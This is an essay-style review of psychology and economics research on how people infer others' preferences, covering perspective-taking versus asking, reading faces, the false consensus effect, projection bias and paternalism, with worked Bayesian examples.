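Someone who picked numbers at random would get about 2.9 statements exactly right, so after ten years together, the control group beat chance by only two statements. Asking about every statement reduced the average error by 40%. Those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half, because the survey's designers had chosen largely unrelated statements. In everyday life, one answer often helps with the next question. For example, a man who learns that his wife would love a year in Paris can guess that she would probably enjoy a weekend there.

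Participants who had just heard their partner's opinions were about as confident as those who hadn't, and the perspective takers overestimated how many answers they had got exactly right by a factor of more than three. If people can't tell which method works better, they have little reason to switch to it.

Each group had only about 20 couples, and writing about someone's day may be a poor way to prepare for questions about the police. In two earlier experiments with similar statements, participants who imagined their partner's reaction to each statement had average errors of 1.52 and 1.71, compared with 1.56 and 1.71 in the control groups. The larger error in the last experiment may therefore be partly due to the writing exercise. The benefit of asking may also be somewhat inflated, because people who have just stated an opinion aloud may be more likely to stick to it a few minutes later.

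*(Not) Knowing how to know others* (2021), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, tested whether asking helps people predict others' preferences, and studied only preferences. Pairs of people in the United States and China took part online, with one member predicting which activities the other liked. Asking made predictions more accurate in both countries. When predictors could choose which statements to ask about, they were more accurate on those than on the ones they skipped. They were overconfident whether or not they had asked.

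These experiments can't show how often people's answers are false, because if someone gives the same false answer to her partner and on the questionnaire, her partner's prediction counts as correct. Eyal and colleagues acknowledge that people may lie or not know their own minds, but argue that asking only has to be better than the alternatives. That seems right for conscious opinions but is less clear for the reasons behind a choice, which people often explain badly.

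### Why the results are compatible

The two papers can seem to give opposite advice because they tested different ways of taking another person's perspective. The Association for Psychological Science summarises the picture experiments as showing that we should put ourselves in other people's shoes. In those experiments, people saw what the other person had seen, which gave them new information, as asking a partner did in the other experiments. Eyal and colleagues found that telling people to put themselves in someone else's shoes didn't help, and those people only imagined the other person's point of view, using what they already knew. Epley worked on both papers, and the later one explains the results in this way.

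An observer could imagine Mara's walk at length without discovering that her former boyfriend works at the near café. If he walked her route, he might notice the man behind the counter or a long queue there. If he asked her, she might tell him.

Sharing the situation helps less when people react to it differently. Eyal and colleagues' own data show this. Strangers saw the same art, videos and jokes and predicted each other's ratings, but in the control groups the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only 0.35 for art, 0.19 for the videos and 0.16 for the jokes. The researchers had made disagreement about the jokes likely by choosing sexist ones aimed at men or women and mostly pairing men with women. By contrast, the picture experiments used emotional images, to which most people react in much the same way.

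When partners predicted how much each other liked various activities, their predictions correlated with actual liking at 0.64 and 0.68. They knew each other well, but some of their accuracy probably came from knowing what people in general like and dislike, such as that hardly anybody likes doing the dishes.

Even someone who tries to recreate another person's situation may recreate a different one. Eyal and colleagues mention sighted people who walk around a room blindfolded to find out what lifelong blindness is like. These people learn what it is like to have just lost their sight, which may be quite different from never having had it.

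Neither paper compares seeing the situation with asking, so we can't conclude from them which is better overall. An observer can probably judge well how someone felt about a frightening picture by looking at the picture. But if he wants to know whether she would like to live in Paris, looking at Paris will help him much less than asking her.

### Reading a face in its situation

The picture experiments might suggest that faces are nearly useless as evidence. But the observers in those experiments were predicting a feeling that the picture had already made fairly easy to predict. A face may add more when the observer knows what happened and wants to find out what the person had hoped for. He can combine the two by considering each possible combination of desires and beliefs, and asking how likely it would make both her action and her reaction to the outcome:

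P(desires, beliefs | action, outcome, face) is proportional to P(desires, beliefs) × P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(face | desires, beliefs, outcome)

This version assumes that only her desires and beliefs affect both what she does and how she looks, and that the outcome is not evidence of what she wanted.

In the example of Mara's walk, where the extra distance lowered her utility by 1, the observer's probability that she much prefers the far café's coffee rose to 0.73 when he saw her go there. If she then finds a sign saying that the coffee machine is broken, and looks disappointed, he learns more. He thinks there is an 80% chance that she would look disappointed if she much preferred this coffee, and a 20% chance if she had no preference between the two cafés' coffee and had come for another reason. Her expression therefore multiplies the odds that she much prefers it by four, which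 raises his probability to 0.92.

If he had watched from across the road, unable to read the sign, he might have thought her expression equally likely whichever coffee she preferred, and his probability would have stayed at 0.73. It would also have stayed there if he had read the sign but not seen her face. He needs the sign to know what she is reacting to and her face to know how she feels about it.

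Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, tested whether people can infer a character's beliefs and desires from her emotional reactions. They varied whether she wanted an outcome, expected it and caused it. Participants inferred her desires in all conditions. When she had observed the outcome without causing it, how well they inferred her beliefs depended on whether they saw her react only to the actual outcome or also to the outcome she had expected.

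Mara's frown at the sign, for example, suggests that she wanted coffee, but it doesn't show whether she expected to get it. If she was smiling until she read the sign, she probably did. If she was already frowning as she came down the street, someone may have warned her about the machine. Wu and colleagues report that when the character had caused the event herself, participants' judgments also depended on how probable her action was. An observer should therefore consider Mara's action, walking down the street, as well as her frown.

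Young children can infer some of what a person wants and believes from her expressions. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, studied 122 children with an average age of five. When a character looked just as pleased, or just as displeased, about the actual outcome as about the expected one, the children inferred what she wanted but not consistently what she believed. In *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues found that children nearly a year older on average could infer both from whether the expression changed. However, these older children did not treat a look of surprise as a sign that the character had been mistaken.

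An observer can also reason forwards, from what someone wants to how she will feel. Houlihan and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, studied this with a game called "Split or Steal". Two players secretly choose whether to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

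A player's choice is evidence of what she values, which can include money, her reputation and treating the other player well. In an earlier paper, *A generative model of people’s intuitive theory of emotions*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed that observers infer these values from a single choice, then use them to predict how the player will react to the result. A player who splits and loses everything because the other player steals might feel betrayed, while a player who steals might feel foolish if the other player steals too.

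In the 2023 study, observers predicted 20 emotions for 20 players. Houlihan and colleagues report that their model, given the same description of events, could quantitatively simulate those predictions. This is evidence about how observers reason, not how accurate they are, because the model reproduced what observers expected the players to feel.

The model worked from descriptions of events, not faces, but an observer also needs forward predictions to interpret a face. Suppose a player splits, loses everything and laughs. If she had wanted the money badly, laughter would be unlikely, so the observer should give more weight to the possibility that she cared more about being seen as generous. She may also laugh when she is upset. An observer who has never seen her upset has to estimate how likely that is, and he may do so by imagining what expression he would make.

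## Is it a mistake to assume that others resemble oneself?

An observer who has never seen a woman upset, and interprets her laugh by imagining his own face, is assuming that she resembles him. Some of this projection is statistically sound, although it is harder to determine how much, and psychologists treated it as an error for decades. In 1931 Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport noticed that the more students admitted to cheating in an exam, the more they expected that others had cheated too. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, write that more than a hundred later studies found a similar link, and that early researchers took it for irrational projection.

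### The false consensus effect

Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House named the false consensus effect in 1977. In their best-known experiment, they asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students were free to refuse, and they also estimated what percentage of other students would agree. The average estimate was 62% among those who agreed and 33% among those who refused.

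In the false consensus effect, people who make a choice give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who make the opposite choice. This can happen even when neither group overestimates it. When Krueger and Clement asked students at Brown University how many people like poetry, those who liked it guessed 56% on average and those who didn't guessed 48%. In the national sample used for comparison, 62% liked it, so even the students who liked poetry underestimated how common their taste was.

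In Krueger and Clement's reconstruction, Ross and his colleagues had two reasons for calling the effect irrational. One is that a person's own choice is a single case, which she should ignore if she knows anything about other people. The other is that only one percentage of students would wear the board, so if one group's average estimate is 62% and the other's is 33%, at least one group is wrong. If everybody ignored their own choice, the two averages would be the same.

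The second reason shows that somebody is wrong, but people can reason well and still be wrong. Krueger and Clement imagine a woman who draws a blue chip from an urn of unknown contents, while her fiancé draws nothing. She should expect more blue chips in the urn than he does. Their estimates differ because they have different evidence, so at least one estimate will be wrong even though neither person has made a mistake in reasoning.

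### A sample of one

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the Stanford students were in the same position as this couple. A student who agrees to wear the board has learned what one student does when asked, and this is some evidence about what others would do, even though that student is herself.

How much it is worth depends on what she believed before. Suppose she had no idea how many students would agree, and thought every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely. That gives 101 possibilities with a probability of about 0.0099 each, and her best estimate is their average, 50%. Then she agrees. By Bayes' rule, each possibility gains or loses probability according to how likely it made her own "yes":

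- If 80% of students would agree, a "yes" was 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely as she had thought overall, so the probability of this percentage rises to 0.0158.
- If 20% would agree, a "yes" was only 0.4 times as likely, so the probability falls to 0.0040.
- She can rule out 0%, because she agreed herself.

If she multiplies each percentage by its new probability and adds the results, she gets 67%. A student who refuses gets 33% by the same steps. In general, someone who starts with no idea of the proportion and then sees k people out of n agree should estimate it at (k + 1)/(n + 2). With one case, this gives 2/3 after a "yes" and 1/3 after a "no".

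The averages in the experiment were 62% and 33%, almost what perfect reasoners would have answered if they had started from complete ignorance. If a student who said "yes" and one who said "no" had learned of each other's choice, both should have changed their estimates to 50%.

But the students already knew something about other students from living among them. If a student's general knowledge of her classmates was as informative as watching ten of them decide, then by the same rule her own choice should have moved her estimate by 1/13, or about 8 percentage points, instead of 33. Dawes showed that a large gap between the groups can be rational, but whether it was at Stanford depends on what the students already knew, which nobody measured.

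A simpler argument for projection needs no assumption about earlier beliefs. If 70% of people like coffee, and everyone assumes that most people share their taste, then 70% of people are right. The same reasoning applies to any question that divides people unevenly, because more people are in the majority than in the minority, by definition. Krueger and Clement extend this to several questions at once. Suppose 70% of filmgoers like actor A, 70% like B, 30% like C and 30% like D, and a person's opinion of one actor says nothing about her opinion of another. For 65% of filmgoers, their own likes are a positive guide to which actors are popular, for 8% they are misleading, and for the rest they are no guide. But a filmgoer can't tell from her own likes which group she is in.

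### How much weight one's own preference deserves

Most preferences come in degrees. Suppose an observer wants to guess how much Mara likes coffee on a scale from 0 to 10. He knows that the average rating is 5 and that his own is 9. He could ignore himself and guess 5, project completely and guess 9, or guess something in between.

Let x be how far his own preference lies from the average, and y how far hers does. He guesses that y is wx, where w is the weight he gives to his own preference. If his preference and hers vary by the same amount from pair to pair, and r is the correlation between them, his average squared error is

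variance × (1 + w² − 2wr)

The 1 comes from the variation in her preference. The w² comes from the variation in his, which enters his guess whether or not it is related to hers. The last term is how much their similarity reduces the error. The error is smallest when w equals r, where it is 1 − r² times the variance.

| What the observer does | Error if r = 0.3 | Error if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores himself (w = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
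| Uses the best weight (w = r) | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Projects completely (w = 1) | 1.40 | 0.60 |

If r is 0.3, he should guess that Mara's liking is 5 + 0.3 × 4, or 6.2. Complete projection, a guess of 9, would on average be less accurate than guessing the average of 5. If r is 0.7, his best guess is 7.8, and even complete projection is much more accurate than guessing the average. Complete projection is better than guessing the average only when r is above one half. Some projection helps whenever r is above zero, as long as w stays below 2r. For example, an observer whose correlation with Mara is 0.3 could give his own liking a weight of 0.5, well above the best weight of 0.3, and still do slightly better than if he guessed the average.

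The correlation, r, depends on what the observer knows and what he has in common with Mara. If he really knows the average and Mara is a stranger drawn at random from the whole population, r is zero and he can't infer anything about her taste from his own. It rises above zero when they share something, such as a city, a profession or a marriage. It also rises when he doesn't know the average, because his own taste is then evidence of it. For Dawes's student, uncertainty about the percentage before she chooses implies a correlation of exactly 1/3 between her answer and another student's. After choosing, she should therefore move her estimate a third of the way from 50% to 100%, which is 67%. The correlation may be much lower if the observer relies on a passing thirst, or an ideal of how people should live, instead of a settled taste.

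The formula also assumes that the observer has a good idea of the average preference. Suppose his estimate is off by an amount with half the variance of people's preferences, unrelated to his own taste. With r at 0.3, the best weight on his own preference rises from 0.3 to about 0.53, with the rest on his estimate of the average. Complete projection now has an error of 1.40, compared with 1.50 for relying only on that estimate. The less an observer knows about other people, the more he should rely on his own preferences, even if he isn't much like them.

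### Consumers, classmates and spouses

In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) tested whether people give their own attitudes too much or too little weight when predicting other people's. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student in their own graduate school, or their own spouse. Hoch then worked out how much weight each participant should have given their own attitudes relative to whatever else they knew.

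The participants projected a good deal, but 65% of them would have been more accurate if they had projected more. The share who projected too much was 63% among those who predicted consumers' attitudes, but only 16% among those who predicted their fellow students and 24% among those who predicted their spouses.

This is roughly what the formula predicts. Graduate students probably have less in common with the average married consumer than with one another, and people tend to marry someone who shares many of their views. But similarity doesn't fully explain the results. Some participants overestimated how much others agreed with them, yet could still have made better predictions by relying more on their own views. Hoch attributes this to people's apparent difficulty in finding other useful information about the person or group and using it consistently. A wife may know a great deal about her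 husband, for example, without knowing which facts bear on his view of a new tax.

Hoch could calculate the best weights because he had everybody's actual answers. Someone making a prediction doesn't have those answers, and a relative guessing what an unconscious patient would want can't check the guess at all. But the study does show that "people project too much" is false as a general rule, because most people in two of the three groups didn't.

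### When people have evidence about others

If people project because they lack better evidence, they should project less once they have it. Krueger and Clement tested this in three experiments and found that people still gave their own responses extra weight.

In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, 122 students at Brown University said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I have no fear of spiders", and later estimated what percentage of people would agree with each one. To separate excessive projection from the right amount, they looked at the errors in these estimates. Someone who gives her own answers the right weight should overestimate agreement about as often on statements she agrees with as on those she rejects. If she gives her own answers too much weight, she will tend to guess too high on the statements she agrees with and too low on the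 others. Krueger and Clement call this pattern the truly false consensus effect.

The students showed this bias. The average correlation between a student's answers and the direction of his or her errors was small, at 0.16, but it was positive for most students. Warning some students about the bias beforehand did not measurably change it, and neither did showing them the true percentage after every estimate. That feedback did make their estimates less extreme, and it cut the average error from about 22 percentage points to about 19.

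The same data contain a good argument for projection. The students' estimates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true percentages, and this fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. The students projected too much, but without projection they would have had no idea which statements were popular. The students whose views were typical should have projected most, but they projected no more than the others, apparently because people don't know how typical they are.

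The second experiment compared the influence of a person's own answer with that of somebody else's. Ninety-seven students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated what percentage of people agreed with it. They then saw the answer of another person, whom they believed a computer had picked at random. Statistically, the two answers are equally informative, so students who agreed and saw a stranger disagree should make the same estimate as those who disagreed and saw a stranger agree. But the first group estimated 59% and the second 47%. Overall, a student's own answer made a difference of 21 points to the estimate, and the stranger's answer 9.5 points.

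These students also expected the stranger to project. They thought someone who agreed with the statement would estimate 66%, and someone who disagreed would estimate 48%. This gap is nearly as large as the one between the students' own first estimates. So they understood that people's estimates depend on their views, but they hardly corrected their own estimates.

In their third experiment, Krueger and Clement described the Stanford sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked what percentage of people had agreed to wear the sign. The students then estimated again, supposing that they had met one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty, with no refusals. They also said whether they would have worn the board themselves. At first, willing students' estimates were about 20 points higher than those of unwilling students. After twenty volunteers in a row, the gap was still 15 points,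 with willing students estimating 67% and unwilling students 52%. Under the rule that produced Dawes's two thirds, a student who counted herself along with the twenty would have estimated about 96% if she was willing and 91% if she wasn't.

Both groups' estimates were therefore much too low, and their larger error was giving too little weight to other people's choices. Another 97 students made a milder version of this error in a task with blue and red chips, which didn't involve anyone's tastes. After drawing one blue chip from an urn that could hold any mixture, 75% of them still estimated that half the chips were blue, although the rule gives two thirds. After twenty blue chips, their average estimate was 84%, when the answer was 95%.

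This is a problem for Dawes's argument, at least if it is meant to describe how people think. If students reasoned that one case is informative, they should have reasoned the same way about one chip or one stranger. Most of them ignored the chip, and hearing about one volunteer didn't change the average estimate. Yet their estimates differed by 20 points depending on which choice they imagined making themselves. Krueger and Clement conclude that people don't treat themselves as a sample of one. The thought that "most people are like me" seems to come automatically, and when a person knows nothing else, it happens to produce about the right answer.

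One weakness of the experiment is that the twenty volunteers were imaginary. A student who would have hated to wear the board may have doubted that twenty people in a row would agree to wear it, or suspected that those who agreed were more likely to talk about it afterwards. The students also had nothing to gain from an accurate estimate.

Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel changed both of these things in an experiment published in 2000, paying people for accuracy and showing them the actual choices of some of the other participants. The false consensus effect disappeared. In their 2012 paper, however, it came back when participants had to make a small effort to find out what the others had chosen. Perhaps people can weigh others' choices properly when shown them, but often don't bother to look.

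That explanation doesn't quite fit Krueger and Clement's third experiment, in which the twenty volunteers appeared on the page. The difference may be due to the payment or to the choices being real. Either way, both sets of results imply that once an observer of Mara can find out what other people chose, his own taste deserves very little weight, and that he can't count on himself to reduce that weight without deliberate effort.

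### Whom people project onto

In two papers from 2004, Daniel Ames argued that people project onto someone who seems similar to them, but use a stereotype of the person's group when the person seems different. This fits an earlier experiment by Krueger and Zeiger, whose participants projected too much when they made estimates about people in general or their own gender, but not about the other gender.

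Changing methods in this way makes sense if the feeling of similarity matches the real correlation. When r is low, one's own reaction should get little weight, and a stereotype provides a rough idea of the group's average. But r can be well above zero even for people who seem quite different. A man who finds a film boring has some evidence of whether women will like it, and if he ignores that and relies on a stereotype, his prediction may be less accurate.

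Sometimes an observer knows that the other person chose differently. For example, someone who uses the near café may see Mara walk past it. *Conditional Projection* (Orhun and Urminsky, 2013) found that people still project in such cases, though less obviously, whereas earlier research had suggested that they stop. Before the 2008 US presidential election, Orhun and Urminsky asked supporters of Barack Obama and John McCain to rate both candidates and to estimate how the other candidate's supporters would rate both. Obama supporters who thought fairly well of McCain believed that McCain supporters thought fairly well of Obama. Obama supporters who liked Obama more also thought that McCain supporters liked McCain more.

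People matched their own chosen option with the other person's chosen option, and their rejected option with the other person's rejected one. Orhun and Urminsky found the same pattern in choices between products, and also when they changed how much participants liked the options. An observer who picks the near café but thinks the far one is almost as good will therefore tend to assume that Mara, who walked to the far one, thinks the near one is almost as good. If he can't stand the far café, he will tend to assume that she can't stand the near one. Her walk shows which café she preferred that day but not how strongly, and he has inferred the strength of her preference from his own.

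People's hopes also affect how much they project. In *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, Toma and Woltin (2012) accept that projection is rational for someone with no other information. But they describe experiments in which people projected their own traits onto an unknown partner more strongly when they expected to cooperate than when they expected to compete. In two other experiments, people projected onto a partner when they thought their joint task would probably succeed, but showed no sign of it when they thought the task would probably fail. In another, they projected only if the researchers had told them that the success would come from their own qualities.

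Expecting to win doesn't change the correlation between two strangers, so it shouldn't change how much weight each gives to himself or herself when judging the other. If people project in only one of these conditions, they must be getting the weight wrong in at least one of them. Toma and Woltin suggest that people like to think their own qualities lead to success, and so expect a good partner to share them.

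A recent experiment, reported in Stanley, Zhang and Lewis's *Inferring Hidden Motives*, found no reliable projection. In small groups, 73 students played repeated rounds of a simple game. In each round, one player chose between two ways of allotting points, for example five for herself and two for the other player, or four for each. The other player predicted her choice and then saw it. The students took both roles. Stanley and colleagues used the students' choices to estimate how much each student cared about his or her own points, the other player's points and the gap between the two. They used the predictions to estimate what each student had expected other people to care about before seeing them choose.

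If the students had been projecting, the generous ones should have started out expecting generosity, but the correlation between how much a student cared about the other player's points and how much they expected others to care was 0.03. For the other quantities it ranged from −0.09 to 0.20, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. The averages are also evidence against complete projection. If all the students had expected others to be like themselves, their average expectation would have matched their average preference, but they expected people to be less selfish than the choosers turned out to be. They also expected people to mind having less than the other player more than they minded having more, whereas the choices suggested the opposite. The students seem to have started with a general picture of people that was partly wrong.

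The experiment can't rule out a modest amount of projection. With 73 people, an observed correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.2 and 0.26. Stanley and colleagues also had to estimate seven quantities for each student from some 60 choices. In simulations, their method recovered a chooser's generosity well, with a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and true values, but the correlation for one of the other quantities was only 0.37. Errors of that size make any real link between two estimates look weaker. The students also saw the other player's actual choice after every prediction, so within a few rounds they had better evidence than their own tastes.

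## When does an observer's own condition or ideal distort the inference?

Suppose the observer has just eaten salted peanuts when Mara walks by. By Dawes's argument, his lasting taste for coffee is some evidence of hers. But his thirst is no evidence about her, because it came from the peanuts and she hasn't had any. If he still concludes that she must want a drink, he can't defend this as the best use of limited information, since he knows why he is thirsty. An ideal can mislead him too. His belief that people ought to save more is little evidence of how much Mara wants to save.

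### Predicting a taste from inside another state

Economists worked out a model of this mistake for people who are predicting their own future. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, propose that people know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. In their simplest version,

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

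Here α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0, the person predicts correctly, and if it is 1, she expects to want later exactly what she wants now.

Suppose a sandwich is worth 10 to the marathon runner when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and her α is 0.4. If she is full now and will be hungry later, she predicts that a sandwich will then be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2, or 6.8. If she is hungry now and will be full later, she predicts 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10, or 5.2. If a sandwich costs the equivalent of 4, she will buy one in the second case and regret it.

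Loewenstein and colleagues take some of their best evidence from a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. The options were fruit and less healthy snacks such as crisps and chocolate bars. Some workers chose at a time of day when they were hungry and others just after lunch, and the snack would arrive at one of those two times.

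| State when choosing | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% chose the unhealthy snack | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

If 78% and 26% reflect what people really want in the two states, the choices of workers who were hungry but choosing for a time when they would be full were 31% of the way from what they would want then to what they wanted now. For workers who were full but choosing for a time when they would be hungry, the figure was 42%. These percentages are based on shares of people, not utilities, so they give only a rough idea of α. Inexperience is a poor explanation for the errors, because everybody in the experiment had been hungry and full thousands of times.

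Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a simplification. It uses the same α for all of a person's states, although somebody who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine can probably imagine thirst better than craving. Noise may be an exception to the whole idea, because people mispredict even the direction in which their feelings will change. They expect to get used to noise but tend to find it more irritating over time.

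### From a future self to other people

The same formula can describe predictions about someone else, with that person's state in place of the future one. In a 2000 experiment, Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein gave coffee mugs to some participants and not to others. The owners wanted $6.37 on average to sell their mugs, while the others would pay $1.85. Each side then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners thought buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers thought owners would ask $4.39. Both groups adjusted in the right direction but stopped a little over halfway, which corresponds to an α of about 0.45. Woltin and his co-authors write that such errors lead to worse results in negotiations, and that similar errors contribute to health care workers undertreating patients.

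Predicting another person's reactions can go wrong in more ways than predicting one's own. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Changing Places*, divide the task into two judgments. People first predict how they would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for how they think the other person differs from them. A buyer who underestimates how attached she would become to a mug will therefore misjudge its owner, even if she is right that they are alike.

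Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) tested whether bodily states affect such judgments. As described in *Failures in Forecasting* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023), participants read a short story about three hikers stranded overnight in the woods, imagined being one of them, and said whether hunger or thirst would be more unpleasant. Those who had just done at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise were more likely to say thirst. Exercise had changed the judgment even though the hikers' situation was the same for every reader. But the hikers were imaginary, so no one could check which group was closer to the truth. Perhaps the people who had exercised remembered better how bad thirst is.

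Two later experiments by O'Brien and Ellsworth found the same kind of error. According to their abstract, reproduced in Bownds (2012), *we dont project our visceral states*, people who were outdoors in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated how much thirst bothered others. Both effects disappeared when participants thought the others held opposing political views. Political views don't affect how thirsty salt makes people, so an observer weighing evidence would have made the same estimates for allies and opponents.

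### Counting symbols when fresh and when tired

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch designed an experiment to compare the predictions with the truth. They recruited 1,566 people online, who all did the same dull task. In each round, participants counted how many times a symbol, such as a question mark, appeared in a grid of 150 characters, which took about 75 seconds.

Some participants, the workers, did either 5 rounds, which left them relatively fresh, or 20, which left them relatively tired. They then stated the most extra rounds they would do for a bonus, which was $2 for fresh workers and $3 for tired ones. A computer drew a number between 0 and 100. If the number was below the worker's answer, she had to do that many rounds to earn the bonus. Otherwise she did no more work and got no bonus. A worker who overstated her limit might have to do more rounds than the bonus was worth to her, and one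 who understated it might miss a bonus she would gladly have earned.

Fresh workers were willing to do 21.3 rounds for $2 (10.6 per dollar), and tired workers 20.4 rounds for $3 (6.8 per dollar). Tiredness may not explain all of this difference. If each extra round is harder to face than the last, a third dollar will buy fewer rounds than either of the first two. Under one simple assumption about effort, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch calculate that the larger bonus alone would have reduced the figure to 8.7 rounds per dollar, which still leaves a clear effect of tiredness.

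Another 666 people, the predictors, guessed these averages. They also did 20 rounds of the task, and guessed after 5 rounds, after 20 or both. Each guess within 5 rounds of the true average earned 50 cents.

| Predictors | Workers | Average guess, in rounds per dollar | Truth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Fresh | 10.81 | 10.64 | +2% |
| Tired | Tired | 6.65 | 6.81 | −2% |
| Fresh | Tired | 10.22 | 6.81 | +50% |
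| Tired | Fresh | 8.44 | 10.64 | −21% |

The last two rows include only first guesses because an earlier guess might influence a later one. Fresh predictors expected almost as many rounds per dollar from tired workers as from fresh ones, as if another fifteen rounds would hardly matter.

Predictors in the same state as the workers were accurate only as a group. A typical fresh predictor's guess about fresh workers was off by about 11 rounds, when the right answer was 21, but the guesses that were too high and those that were too low cancelled out. Being in the same state removed only the error that the predictors had in common.

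### How much of the error was projection?

Dawes's defence of projection works badly for the tired predictors. They had been fresh less than half an hour before, and the instructions had told them then that they would be guessing about fresh workers. A tired predictor who uses himself as a sample of one should go by how he felt after 5 rounds rather than how he feels after 20.

The clearest evidence comes from 223 predictors who guessed the fresh workers' average twice and became less accurate as they gained experience of the task. After 5 rounds, their guesses were accurate on average. After 20 rounds, they could have repeated those guesses but lowered them by 4.2 rounds, or about 19%, and the number of guesses close enough to earn money fell by about 26%.

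Fresh predictors may have erred partly out of ignorance, because they had not yet done 20 rounds and might not have known how tedious the task would become. To separate ignorance from projection, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch assume that projection distorted the fresh predictors' guesses by the same 21% as the tired predictors'. The true figure was 6.8 rounds per dollar, and fresh predictors overestimated it by 3.4, or 50%. Projection would account for 1.4 of those 3.4 rounds. The other 2.0, which is 29% of the true figure and more than half of the error, could be due to uncertainty about the task. This estimate depends on the assumption that projection is equally strong in both directions.

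The results for tired predictors also vary somewhat. One group guessed about tired workers while fresh, then about fresh workers while tired. Its second guess averaged 11.24 rounds per dollar, slightly above the truth, although projection should have made it too low. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suspect that the high first guess pulled up the second. They had anticipated this problem and included a group that guessed only when tired, which is the source of the 21% figure.

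The tired predictors may have been projecting what they knew instead of how they felt. They had learned how tedious the task becomes, and they may have forgotten that fresh workers hadn't. This can't explain the fresh predictors' overestimates, because they had no such knowledge to project. But a critic could attribute those overestimates to ignorance of the tedium, and so explain both groups' errors without assuming that anyone projected their tiredness or lack of it.

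A further group of 298 workers predicted, after 5 rounds, how many more they would do for $3 once they had finished 20. Their average prediction was 22.1 rounds, close to the 20.4 that the ordinary tired workers had chosen, so fresh people seem to have had a fairly good idea of how the task would wear on them. Fresh predictors guessed 30.7 for other people in the same position. This comparison is the best evidence against ignorance of the task as the main cause of the overestimate, since ignorance should have led the workers who predicted their own behaviour to make nearly as large an error.

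The later choices of the 298 workers weaken this reply. After finishing their 20 rounds, they were willing to do only 17.0 more, so their predictions were 30% too high by that measure. Nobody knows why they chose less work than the ordinary tired workers, who had not made a prediction.

People made smaller errors about their future selves (30%) than about others (50%), but this doesn't establish that they project more onto others. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch drew roughly that conclusion in an earlier draft, *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias* (2021). In the 2023 version they call the evidence suggestive and explain that it depends on how much of each error comes from uncertainty. If the share is the same for both, people do project more onto others. But if the workers knew exactly how tedious they would find the task, the whole 30% would be projection, compared with perhaps 21%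 for predictions about others, and the order would be reversed. The abstract of the published article, *Failures in Forecasting*, mentions the comparison without ranking the two.

### Choosing for others according to one's own ideals

People who decide what others may have can also rely on their own preferences. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) studied this in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, where participants called choice architects decided which of three options another person, the chooser, could have. Each option paid one sum that day and another six months later, and options that paid more that day paid less in total.

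When one of the options was nothing now and €15 later, 15% of the architects withheld the option of €2 now and €9 later, and 31% withheld €4 now and €2 later. They could instead have sent the chooser a message or marked an option as inadvisable. Withholding an option did not spare the chooser a struggle with temptation, because he ranked all three options without knowing which were available. Most architects believed that their restrictions would do the chooser good.

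An architect might remove the impatient option for either of two reasons. She may always take the earlier money herself, wish she didn't, and assume that the chooser has the same weakness. Ambuehl and colleagues call this mistakes-projective paternalism. If it were common, the architects who chose impatiently for themselves would have imposed the most patience on others. Alternatively, she may be patient, approve of patience, and treat her own preferences as a guide to what is good for the chooser, which they call ideals-projective paternalism. If this were common, the patient architects would have been the strictest, and they were. They were also more convinced that restrictions helped.

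The same pattern appeared in participants' views on real policies. Lighter drinkers were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction, where they would not have to pay them. If people mainly wanted to protect others from their own vices, we would expect heavier drinkers to have favoured the increase more.

The architects do not seem to have imposed this sort of restriction because they thought people find immediate rewards too tempting, although economists often defend it that way. When Ambuehl and colleagues delayed all the payments, so that nobody could get money immediately, the architects imposed slightly more patience than before.

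An architect who projects her ideals may believe that the chooser shares them, or may think they are right whether or not he does. Only the belief is an inference about what he wants, and it was often wrong because architects overestimated how closely other people's choices would resemble their own. Patient architects imposed stricter limits than impatient ones, yet both expected their limits to affect choosers about equally often. A patient architect who removes "€4 now" may suppose that hardly anyone wanted it, and so restrict more people than she realises. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch report that this false consensus persisted in two settings where participants had information about what a particular person, or people in general, preferred.

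Still, the architects considered the chooser's wishes. They imposed much more patience on people who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on people who were content to be impatient.

In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) examined what happens when the architect knows what the chooser wants. The choice was between a safe €15 and a lottery worth €16 on average. Some architects knew which option their chooser would have preferred if fully informed, though he lacked information about the lottery. They could have given him that option. His preference did influence them, but Grossmann could not rule out that their own preference mattered just as much.

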